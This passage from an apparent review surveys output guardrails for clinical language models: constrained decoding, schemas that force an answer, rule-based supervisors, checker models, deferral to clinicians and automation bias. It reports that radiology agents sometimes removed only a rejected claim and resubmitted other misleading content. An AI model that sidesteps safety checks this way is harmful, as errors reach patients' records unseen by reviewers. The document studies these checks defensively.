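Medical coding is the clearest example of how a valid output can be wrong, because every code on the list is real. A prompt alone may not even keep a model to the right list. *Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models tended to use the US billing version of ICD-10 despite instructions to avoid it. A prefix tree containing only the standard codes would have blocked any code found only in the billing version.

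Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) used such a constraint in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Portuguese death certificates, then had it name the underlying cause of each death. Constrained decoding ensured that every answer was the description of a valid ICD-10 code.

The model chose the same code as the human coders for 80.6% of the 84,292 test certificates. Many of the others got a closely related code, often a general one for a condition "not otherwise specified". But 7.5% got a code from the wrong chapter of the classification, which might mean recording a cancer as heart disease.

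Agreement varied widely between causes of death. The model agreed with the human coders on 90.7% of deaths from cancers and other tumours, but on only 44.1% of those from external causes such as accidents and assaults. It agreed on 52.9% of deaths in people under 25. On certificates from a later six-month period, overall agreement fell to 74.7%. Another 71 certificates from that period had codes that were absent from the training data. The model got only one of them right, even though the codes' descriptions were on the list it was permitted to generate.

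Letters to patients combine fixed text with text that the model has to write. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) used open models to explain a tumour board's decision to the patient in plain German. They had tried giving the model a template to fill in, but it changed headings, added sections and left out mandatory fields. They therefore used a JSON schema with constrained decoding, and a separate program put the model's text into a standard letter.

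The schema guarantees the fixed parts, so clinicians need to review only the sections the model wrote. This is a sensible way to reduce their work, but the researchers did not measure how much time it saved.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote two letters for each of 25 patients, one from instructions alone and one from instructions plus an expert-written example for each section. Seven cancer specialists reviewed the letters, with two reading each one, and marked errors as critical if they could harm the patient. They found critical errors in 5 of the 25 letters written without examples (20%) and in 10 of the 25 written with them (40%). With so few letters, the difference could be due to chance.

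All 50 letters had the required structure. The letters generated with examples also scored higher on automatic measures, because their wording was closer to that of letters by experts. But in six of them, the model had copied the examples' content as well as their style. Some recommended a drug from an example that was not indicated for the patient. Others cited trials from an example instead of the evidence for the patient's own treatment. A reader who looked up such a trial would find that it existed and might assume the recommendation was sound.

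A stricter schema could prevent some of this copying. Software could build a list of permitted drugs and trials from each patient's tumour-board record, much as AMIE's schema can limit citations to the guidelines it has just retrieved. The model could then not name a drug that appeared only in the example. The list would not have prevented the largest group of critical errors, because it does not identify what the patient needs to read. In those errors, the model misjudged what mattered clinically, for instance by leaving out genetic counselling or explaining a mutation that had no bearing on treatment.

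### Schemas that force an answer

A schema that forces the model to fill a field, like the dose field that accepts only numbers, removes the option to abstain. The other guardrails then have to detect a guess that looks like a fact.

Suppose a woman is admitted with pneumonia. Her note lists methotrexate once a week but gives no dose and does not mention penicillin. Her GP's letter lists kidney disease, but the admission form records none. The table shows what a model might extract under two schemas.

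| Field | In the note | Schema that requires an answer | Schema with values for missing and conflicting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate dose | Not mentioned | 15 mg | Not stated |
| Methotrexate frequency | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly |
| Penicillin allergy | Not mentioned | No | Not stated |
| Kidney disease | Conflicting entries | No | Cannot determine |

Both records are valid under their own schemas, but the first contains three answers that the note does not support. The one about penicillin may be the most dangerous. A doctor who sees "no" in that field cannot tell whether anyone asked the patient, and might prescribe penicillin to a woman who is allergic to it.

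The masking step explains how this happens. Suppose the model would give "not stated" a probability of 0.80, "no" 0.15 and "yes" 0.05. If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", the software discards the 0.80 and rescales the rest:

P(no) = 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75

P(yes) = 0.05 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.25

The model gave a fairly high probability to the note not containing the answer, but after rescaling, the software gives "no" a probability of 75%. An uncertainty score based on the rescaled probabilities would make the guess look much better founded than it is. Recording W, which is only 0.20 here, would reveal the problem.

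"Not stated" and "cannot determine" should be separate values, because the patient can supply a missing allergy but cannot settle a conflict between two documents. Mehenni and Zouaq use a simple version of "not stated" by prompting the model to answer "N/A" if the note contains nothing about a concept. The admission-note study reports gaps in a list of missing or unclear information, but a program that reads only the other fields would miss them.

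A list of codes can force an answer in the same way. Coutinho and colleagues compared their work with an earlier study that used 1,418 codes. Those codes cover 96.2% of the certificates in the newer study's test set, so a system limited to them would have to miscode the other 3.8%. An outdated list causes the same problem. A system limited to a 2019 list would have had to code every COVID-19 death as something else.

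ICD-10 has codes for ill-defined and unknown causes of death, but these are not a substitute for abstention because they describe what is known about the death, and a human coder may choose one with complete confidence. If a system used them whenever the model was unsure, the national statistics would show more unexplained deaths than there were. The value for "cannot determine" should therefore be separate from the ICD-10 codes and send the certificate to a human coder.

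Adding the value does not guarantee that the model will use it well, because some models rarely abstain when they should and others abstain too often. A developer has to count both kinds of mistake on labelled notes.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 notes do not mention penicillin. If the schema requires an answer, the model gives 20 unsupported ones. If the schema also allows "not stated", the model might correctly choose it for 15 of those notes, but also choose it for 4 of the 80 notes that do contain the answer. Unsupported answers then fall from 20 to 5. Coverage falls from 100% to 81%, and a nurse has to ask 19 patients about penicillin, four of them unnecessarily, but that seems well worth the trouble for an allergy.

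### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

Developers disagree about whether a strict format also lowers the quality of a model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite studies of general tasks in which requiring JSON or a similar format changed how well models performed. The format itself could cause such a change, since masking alters the model's probabilities. A badly designed schema or prompt could also cause it, in which case the developer can fix the schema or prompt and keep the format.

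The order of the fields is an obvious possible cause. A schema that, unlike AMIE's, puts the conclusion before the reasoning could perform worse than a free-text prompt that lets the model reason first. Swapping the two fields might eliminate that loss.

Small differences in the prompt can also matter. For some models, the software sends general instructions separately from the user's message, while for others it has to combine them. Yang and colleagues tested both arrangements on Llama-3-8B with the same wording and no enforcement. Invalid outputs rose from 1.7% to 7.9% when the instructions were part of the user's message. Researchers who changed both this arrangement and the format could easily attribute a difference in results to the wrong one.

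The medical tests from 2025 and 2026 do not settle the dispute, because none of them measured reasoning with and without a strict format. Their results on other tasks are mixed:

- In the 2026 test on admission notes, enforcement made one model of three shorten its notes and drop more numbers. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the prompt's wording cannot explain the difference, although a better prompt might have reduced it.
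- In the 2025 test on trial abstracts, the grammar improved the scores greatly, mainly by preventing unreadable records.
- In the 2026 test on death certificates, constrained generation agreed with the human coders on 80.6% of codes. Conventional classifiers, which choose a code without writing any text, agreed on 80.6 to 81.1%. The constraint therefore had no obvious cost for this task, but the researchers did not run the same model without it.

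A fair test would have to score form and content separately. Suppose that, with a prompt alone, a model produces 75 valid records from 100 cases, and 60 of them are correct. With the format enforced, all 100 are valid and 70 are correct. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but accuracy among valid records falls from 80% to 70%, so the same figures could be used to argue that enforcing the format helps or that it harms.

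The two percentages cover different cases, so the fall does not prove that the model now reasons worse. The 25 cases that had no valid record before may be harder. If the model still gets 60 of the original 75 right, and 10 of the other 25, enforcement has not made it less accurate on those 75. Researchers can check this by comparing the two conditions case by case.

For patient safety, the number of wrong records that look right may matter more than either percentage. In this example, enforcement doubles that number from 15 to 30. Without enforcement, the receiving software would have rejected 25 records, and a person would have known something had gone wrong. With enforcement, the software accepts a wrong record in 15 of those 25 cases.

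## How are doubtful outputs routed to clinicians?

A record can be valid but wrong, so the system needs another way to pick out the outputs a clinician should see. Output triage does this by combining the hard rules and the uncertainty score with an estimate of how much harm an error could do.

### The order of the checks

A system could take each draft through these steps and stop at the first one that applies:

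1. Block the draft if it breaks a rule that makes a second attempt too risky, for example by using another patient's record.
2. Repair the draft, by having the model rewrite it, if it breaks a rule the model can fix, such as leaving a field empty.
3. Retry with more evidence if the model abstained or gave no source. The software searches guidelines or the patient's record and adds what it finds to the prompt.
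4. Send the draft to review if repairs and retries have failed, if its uncertainty score is above the threshold, or if an error on this subject could do serious harm.
5. Release the draft.

A rewritten draft has to go through all the steps again because it may contain new errors. The number of attempts needs a limit. A pass that comes only after several attempts deserves suspicion, as does late agreement in ProbeGuard's system.

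The methotrexate reply might pass every rule and have a low uncertainty score. It should still go to review, because a fever can be serious in someone taking this drug.

### Doubt, broken rules and severity

An uncertainty score measures doubt and a hard rule detects a known kind of error, but neither measures how much harm an error would do.

The cost rule shows why severity matters. Suppose again that a deferral does 2 units of harm. The other figures in this table are also invented.

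| Draft | Probability of error | Harm if wrong | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms an appointment time | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Release |
| Advises on a missed dose | 3% | 50 | 1.5 | Release |
| Changes a methotrexate dose | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Review |

A 5% threshold on the probability of error would misroute two of these drafts, sending the appointment to a clinician and releasing the dose change.

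The hospital could release dose changes only if their probability of error were below 2/1,000, or 0.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 labelled dose changes with no errors. Sending every dose change to a clinician, whatever its score, is simpler.

*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, recommends that software always send its drug-interaction alerts to a clinician and never change a medication automatically. Its example is an alert about metoprolol and verapamil, two heart drugs that can slow the heart dangerously when taken together. But GPT-4 missed several important interactions in simulated cases, and a system cannot route an alert that the model never raised. A safer rule would have a clinician review every draft that starts, stops or changes a drug.

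For the same reason, severity should not depend only on the urgency label in the model's draft. A model that misses an emergency will probably label the message "routine". Separate software could check the patient's message and medication list for warning signs, such as a fever in someone taking methotrexate.

### Checking drug-safety reports at GSK

In July 2025, Hakim and colleagues described a system in *Scientific Reports* that uses both rules and scores to route outputs. It processes reports of suspected side effects for the drug company GSK, which has more than 4 million on file. Its model turns a Japanese report containing coded fields and free text into an English account for safety staff.

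The model, mt5-xl, is small by current standards. The researchers trained it further on about 131,000 GSK reports in four languages, along with ordinary translations. Drug-safety experts then reviewed its output for 210 Japanese cases and judged only 73 (35%) clinically accurate, so the routing had to handle mostly inaccurate output. The experts found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 127 cases (60%), and a wrong or missing side effect or outcome in 149 (71%).

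A soft guardrail checks the document before the model translates it. It converts the document into an embedding and measures its distance from the nearest reports in the training data. If the distance is too large, it discards the document or flags it for review. Hakim and colleagues tested this on 80 real reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The AUROC was 0.80, which is modest given that most encyclopaedia articles differ greatly from case reports.

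After translation, a hard guardrail searches the Japanese and English texts for every name in GSK's drug dictionary, matching brand names to generic ones. If a drug appears in only one text, the guardrail removes the case from the normal process so that software or a person can correct it. Hakim and colleagues treat an invented drug name as a "never event", the term hospitals use for a serious, preventable error.

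In a random sample of 20 of the reviewed cases, the check caught every drug name that the model had invented spontaneously. The sample is too small to show that the check never fails. If each case had contained one invented name, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The check also has known gaps. It does not recognise misspelled drug names, so it can miss a misspelling if the correct spelling appears elsewhere in the text. It also does not compare doses, so a translation with the right drug and the wrong dose would pass. A similar check on side effects left many terms unmatched even in human translations, possibly because side effect names contain more ordinary words. If that check could stop a case, it would send many good translations to review.

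The last guardrail calculates the entropy of each token and highlights the most uncertain words for the reviewer. To test it, Hakim and colleagues averaged the entropy over each case and compared the averages with the experts' verdicts. Clinically accurate cases had significantly higher entropy than inaccurate ones, the opposite of the pattern needed to flag errors. Cases with no errors in the drug information also had significantly higher entropy than cases with such errors. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong.

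A threshold on this score would have sent more of the accurate cases to reviewers and released more of the inaccurate ones. A developer could reverse the score, but would first need to show that the relationship holds in new cases.

### A supervisor with five gates

In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a Duke University preprint, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested a system that routes outputs entirely by rules. With each answer, the model has to fill in a "safety card", a JSON object with seven fields, including the type of advice, the model's confidence, any missing information and the patient identifier it used to search the record. The answer and card then pass through five gates.

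| Gate | Number of rules | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | 1 | The card is complete and well formed |
| Authority | 3 | Patients get no diagnosis or treatment recommendation; advice to seek care includes one of 14 set phrases; the text contains no dose or diagnosis that the card fails to declare |
| Completeness | 4 | The model does not recommend treatment while information is missing, and it responds properly to low confidence, contradictions and old data |
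| Tool | 2 | The patient identifier is correct, and at least one search supports any diagnosis or treatment |
| Metamorphic | 4 | Advice changes sensibly when the case changes, for example by not becoming more specific when facts disappear |

A wrong patient identifier blocks the output at once. Most other violations trigger a repair, which the fifteenth rule limits to two attempts. If the repairs fail, the system escalates the case by withholding the output for a clinician to review. When several verdicts apply, block takes priority over escalate, and escalate over repair.

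Several rules depend on the model's assessment of its own output. The low-confidence rule uses the model's stated confidence, which ranked answers poorly in several tests, and the missing-information rule works only if the model detects that something is missing. To use the metamorphic gate, a hospital would have to run each message twice, the second time with an altered version of the case.

The researchers tested five models on 200 invented scenarios and 200 based on hospital records. They ran each test with and without a handoff. With the handoff, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every blocked or escalated output. Without it, the user got the model's output even if the repairs had failed. The table shows the results on the invented scenarios with up to two repairs.

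| Model | Violations with no supervisor | Repairs that succeeded | Blocked | Escalated | Violations with handoff | Violations without handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 4.9% | 30.0% | 48.5% | 3.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 95.5% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 24.0% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
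| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The paper reports violations in at most 6% of cases with the handoff, though its main tables show no rate above 4%. Without the handoff, the rate ranged from 0 to 50% when each model used its best repair settings. A low rate with the handoff is unsurprising, because the fixed message replaces any output that the gates reject. The system withheld 78.5% of Qwen's outputs, which clinicians would have had to handle, but only 0.5% of Claude's.

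Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran argue that repair success rates explain the differences between models when there is no handoff. This fits Qwen, which often produced malformed cards that the repair step could not fix, but not Llama, whose repairs succeeded as often as Claude's. Llama's problem was that 34.5% of its outputs were blocked without any attempt at repair, the same as its violation rate without the handoff. Since only a wrong patient identifier triggers an immediate block, Llama would need better control over which record it searches.

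A more structured repair prompt raised the share of Qwen's outputs that the system released from 21.5% to 51.5%, and violations without the handoff fell to 49.5%. The paper recommends this prompt for general use, but with Meditron it raised violations without the handoff from 13.0% to 20.5%, so a hospital should test the prompt on its own model first.

Constrained decoding, which enforces the schema during generation, could prevent most malformed cards. Further training on safety examples damaged Llama's ability to write valid cards, and on one benchmark its violation rate without a supervisor rose from 12.7% to 51.0%. Adding 400 examples of the correct format lowered the rate to 4.7%. Constrained decoding might have fixed the format without this extra training.

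The violation rates without the handoff are also somewhat uncertain. In one setting, the supervisor detected violations but made no repairs, so without a handoff the outputs should have matched those with no supervisor. But on the invented scenarios, the rates differed for four of the five models, by up to 17 percentage points. Small differences between settings may therefore mean little.

### Following the rules and being safe

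In a larger test, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios drawn from 645 patient encounters at three US hospitals. Without a supervisor, 24.9% of outputs broke a rule. With repairs and the handoff, the system released 98.0% of outputs and the violation rate was 0.0%, compared with 2.4% without the handoff.

An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of these cases without knowing the supervisor's verdicts. Of the 30 released outputs, the physician judged 5 (16.7%) potentially harmful, two of them at the most serious level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug, and none of the gates checks for errors of these kinds.

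With one reviewer and 30 outputs, the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 7 to 34%), but even the low end is well above the violation rate of zero. The violation rate measures how often outputs break the supervisor's rules, so a system that enforces those rules will score well on it.

The other 20 cases in the review had been withheld, so the physician saw only the fixed message. The physician judged none of these messages harmful but said all of them lacked critical information. No clinician took over after the message in the study. A real handoff needs someone to receive the case, because a patient with an emergency who got only the message would have to work out what to do alone.

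On 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B with the supervisor and the handoff had a violation rate of 0.0%, but the system released only 9.8% of its outputs. After further training, it released 64.3%, again with no violations. Because a system can reach zero violations by answering very little, the violation rate, like selective risk, has to be read together with coverage.

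### Rules or a second model

Fixed rules cannot judge whether a plausible statement is true, so a developer might add a second language model to check the first. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated radiology department. Six models acted as agents that could search and write to records. The agents recorded whether someone had communicated an urgent finding, prepared notes for tumour boards, and updated follow-up recommendations.

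Three radiologists helped write the 48 invented cases and set the correct answers. Most cases also had a version with a misleading document, such as a letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Every agent completed each version under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 runs. The safeguards were:

- basic permissions only;
- permissions plus 11 rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report existed and was current;
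- permissions, the rules and a checker, the open model Gemma-4-31B, which compared each proposed entry with the sources.

The safeguard that the paper calls a block works like a repair step. When it rejected an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice.

In one case, a CT scan had shown an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctors. A chest X-ray report from the day before described fluid around the lung and noted that this had been communicated by telephone. The agent added the fluid to the CT record as "communicated", which could have suggested that the doctors also knew about the clot. A rule rejected the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the entry and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

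| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error | Rejected entries | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | None | – |
| With rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| With rules and checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Rules alone reduced high-severity errors, those that could immediately affect a patient's care, by 2.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero. Adding the checker reduced them by a further 3.5 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3). These are averages across the six agents, and comparisons for single agents were too imprecise to show an effect.

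The rules achieved much less here than the Duke rules appeared to. One likely reason is that Eminovic and colleagues counted errors against the radiologists' answers instead of the safeguards' own rules. The tasks also differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

About two thirds of the rejections were unnecessary. Rules and the checker together produced 404 unnecessary rejections in 546 runs, roughly 12 for every run in which the safeguards prevented a high-severity error. These rejections did not measurably reduce the share of tasks the agents completed correctly, because the agents could revise their entries. Sending each rejection to a radiologist instead would have created a much greater burden. Half of the unnecessary rejections by rules alone came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about status that the developers had not defined a check for. A hospital could start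 by improving that rule.

High-severity errors remained in the record in 24% of runs where the safeguard made at least one justified rejection. Sometimes the agent deleted only the rejected claim and resubmitted the remaining misleading content. The software should therefore check the whole entry again after each repair.

For two of the agents, the researchers replaced Gemma with a more capable checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but errors did not fall. Sonnet made about half as many rejections, and no larger share of them was justified. The agents had opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they went on to make an error, and most of the false statements cited it. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that both the checker and the agents found it hard to recognise the information as misleading. They suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and requiring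 a person to confirm before an agent closes a task.

Some systems replace a rejected output without trying to repair it. In *BreastXAgent* (Turab, Vavekanand and Fatima, 2026), a small Llama model wrote short reports from the output of a program that classifies breast density. The software discarded any report that contained a forbidden word or phrase, such as "malignant", "biopsy" or "located at", and used a fixed template instead. This happened for 6.3% of 160 images.

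The final reports passed all of the paper's safety checks, but keyword rules can easily miss forbidden content. One report that the paper presents as a good example describes the image area that most influenced the classifier as "central-to-lower". The prompt had forbidden this kind of interpretation, but the phrase was not on the keyword list. A template is at least predictable, and it suits a report that says little more than the breast density, but it would not suit a reply to a patient with a fever.

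### Retrying only after the model abstains

Searching for evidence on every question takes time, and irrelevant documents can mislead a model that would have answered correctly. *Rethinking LLM Verification*, by Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, uses abstention to decide when to search. Its system has a model verify possible answers to a multiple-choice question as hypotheses. The system adds evidence from a medical ontology only if the model abstains, and then has it try again.

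A second attempt with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 raised the share of MedQA and MedReason questions answered correctly from 82.9 to 92.5%, and accuracy on individual hypotheses from 92.0 to 96.2%. If the researchers counted abstentions as errors, part of the gain came from answering more questions. Even so, the second attempts must often have been right, so a retry could spare clinicians many cases that the model can resolve with a little more information.

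The method depends on the model abstaining at the right times. Ranjan and colleagues found that abstentions were associated with lower confidence, which suggests that they were not random. But a confident wrong answer never triggers the search. In the MedAbstain tests, many models almost never abstained, so this method would do little for them. ProbeGuard instead searches when all the answers agree, so a system could use both methods.

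New evidence also does not always mean the model should now answer. *Confident but unsupported* warns that a model answering from memory can treat a lack of retrieved evidence as reassurance. If a search for a drug's effects on the liver finds nothing, the drug may be safe, or nobody may have studied it. The system should send such cases for review.

### When the clinician is more likely to be right

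All of these routing rules assume that a clinician will do better than the model on the deferred cases. Clinicians may find the same cases difficult, and deferring them then takes time without preventing errors. Learned deferral uses past cases to estimate when the clinician is likely to do better.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built the best-known example, CoDoC, at Google and DeepMind, and describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC works with predictive AI programs, which read a medical image and return a score for how likely a disease is. It was not built for models that write text. CoDoC uses only the score, so the hospital doesn't need to know how the program works internally.

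CoDoC learns from past cases with three pieces of information: the program's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a later test such as a biopsy. For each score z, it estimates whether deferring would be better than using the program's answer. The calculation amounts to

advantage of deferring at z = λ × P(z | disease) × (C₁ − A₁) + (1 − λ) × P(z | no disease) × (C₀ − A₀)

C₁ is the probability that the clinician is right about a patient who has the disease and a score of z, and C₀ is the same probability for a patient with that score who doesn't have the disease. A₁ and A₀ are 1 if the program's answer would be right in the corresponding case and 0 if it would be wrong. The hospital chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much finding disease matters relative to avoiding false alarms. The system defers to the clinician when the advantage is above zero.

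Suppose λ is 0.5 and the program reports cancer whenever its score is above 0.5. The table uses invented probabilities for two scores, each representing a narrow range. The program reports cancer at both scores, so A₁ is 1 and A₀ is 0.

| | Score 0.6 | Score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers with this score | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Clinician finds the cancer (C₁) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Share of healthy patients with this score | 0.04 | 0.002 |
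| Clinician correctly clears the patient (C₀) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Advantage of deferring | −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011 | −0.0225 + 0.0007 = −0.022 |
| Decision | Defer | Use the program's answer |

At 0.6, the clinician would miss a few cancers that the program finds but would prevent many more false alarms. At 0.95, hardly any false alarms are left to prevent.

A simpler method is to test different cutoffs on past cases and keep the ones that give the best results. With few cases, many cutoffs do equally well, and the choice between them is arbitrary. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which usually leaves one clear range of scores to defer to clinicians. The two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better on a US mammography dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

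Dvijotham and colleagues simulated the use of CoDoC on past images. In UK breast screening, where CoDoC deferred to the usual two readers, it gave 25% fewer false positives than those readers alone, with the same detection rate and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, they tested it with five commercial programs on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of them but gave no improvement over the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists.

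The researchers then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two programs. They found almost no improvement, even when they let CoDoC defer up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. A hospital could run the same check before introducing deferral to find out whether its clinicians tend to be right where the program is wrong.

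*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) combined learned deferral with a measure of the model's uncertainty, again for predictive AI. When detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the combined method deferred 36% of patients and learned deferral alone deferred 69%, both with an F1 score of 0.96.

Extending learned deferral to generated text would be harder, because a patient's message can have several good replies. For each past message, the hospital would need an uncertainty score and verdicts on both the model's draft and a reply that a clinician wrote without seeing the draft. Google DeepMind (2023) describes even the original work as a test in a hypothetical medical setting.

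Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, took a step in this direction. Their language model reads a radiologist's report, such as one on an MRI scan of the lower back, and estimates the probability p that the patient has a disorder. The estimate can come from the model's text, from its hidden states or from the average of the two. The system then calculates

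certainty = 2 × |p − 0.5|

which is 0.2 for a probability of 0.6 and 0.9 for a probability of 0.95. It defers cases whose certainty is below a threshold and gives the human reader the model's best reason for the disorder and its best reason against. The model writes text, but the decision is still yes or no, and the rule does not estimate whether the reader is likely to do better.

Strong and colleagues ran a pilot study with the 30 most uncertain reports, about 5% of the test set. The 20 participants were biomedical researchers with no special training in spinal disorders, so the study doesn't show how specialists would use the system. Each participant first answered without help and saw the model's reasons only if their answer differed from the model's. A hospital could use the same order for deferred cases, because a clinician who answers first cannot have copied the model's answer.

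## Does deferral make clinicians safer and faster?

Output triage relies on clinicians to catch errors in the doubtful drafts it sends them. In trials, however, clinicians often miss errors when a computer has already offered an answer. This tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking is called automation bias. Because of it, a guardrail can lower a model's error rate without making patients much safer.

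### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered suggestions, and the other half could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. Nobody had to use the suggestions, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

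Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given error-free suggestions and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) in the preprint. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These scores cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points across them.

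The trial was small, and half of the suggestions given to the flawed group contained an error, a much higher rate than a good model should have. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

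Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

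Automation bias has also harmed patients outside experiments with generative AI. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10% of cases.

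One trial in ordinary care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, so the doctors did not seem to be copying the chatbot's assessments. But the analysis covered the notes as a whole and does not show what the doctors did when an assessment was wrong.

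### When the system withholds its advice

Abstention should prevent automation bias, because clinicians cannot copy advice they do not see. Simulations of deferral usually assume that a clinician who gets no advice performs as well as one working without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

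Their model was predictive and wrote no text. It gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of three causes of acute respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure, and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, and each needed a different treatment.

Each clinician treated nine written cases, the first three without the model. For the other six, one group saw every score. The other group saw some scores replaced by a message that the model deferred to them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect guardrail. The table covers only the conditions whose scores this guardrail would withhold. About nine in ten of those scores were wrong.

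| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated among those who did not need the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated among those who needed the treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the number of extra missed treatments. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians still missed about 11 more than without AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

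They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions that still had scores may also have come to mind more easily. An earlier experiment on a conservation task, in which people saw either all of the AI's advice or none of it, found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong advice. The problem may therefore come from withholding only part of the advice. If so, deleting a doubtful claim from a discharge summary could have a similar effect, because the reader still sees the claims around it.

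Practice with decision-support tools might help. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The study was an online survey with no real patients. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have added to the errors in the later cases with AI. But the study's guardrail used the true diagnoses and caught every wrong score, which no real uncertainty score would do.

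### An interviewer that gives no advice

Guardrailed AMIE is a version of AMIE, the Google research system described earlier, that interviews patients but always leaves any diagnosis or recommendation to a supervising doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues built it on the Gemini 2.0 Flash model (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025).

A second agent checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply up to three times if it finds any. After the interview, the system writes a structured note using constrained decoding and drafts a message to the patient. The supervising doctor reads both later, along with the transcript if needed. The doctor can edit the note and the message, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

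Patient actors performed 60 scenarios with guardrailed AMIE and with two groups of clinicians who had to follow the same ban on advice. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, supervised AMIE and both groups without knowing who had done each interview.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
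|---|---|---|---|
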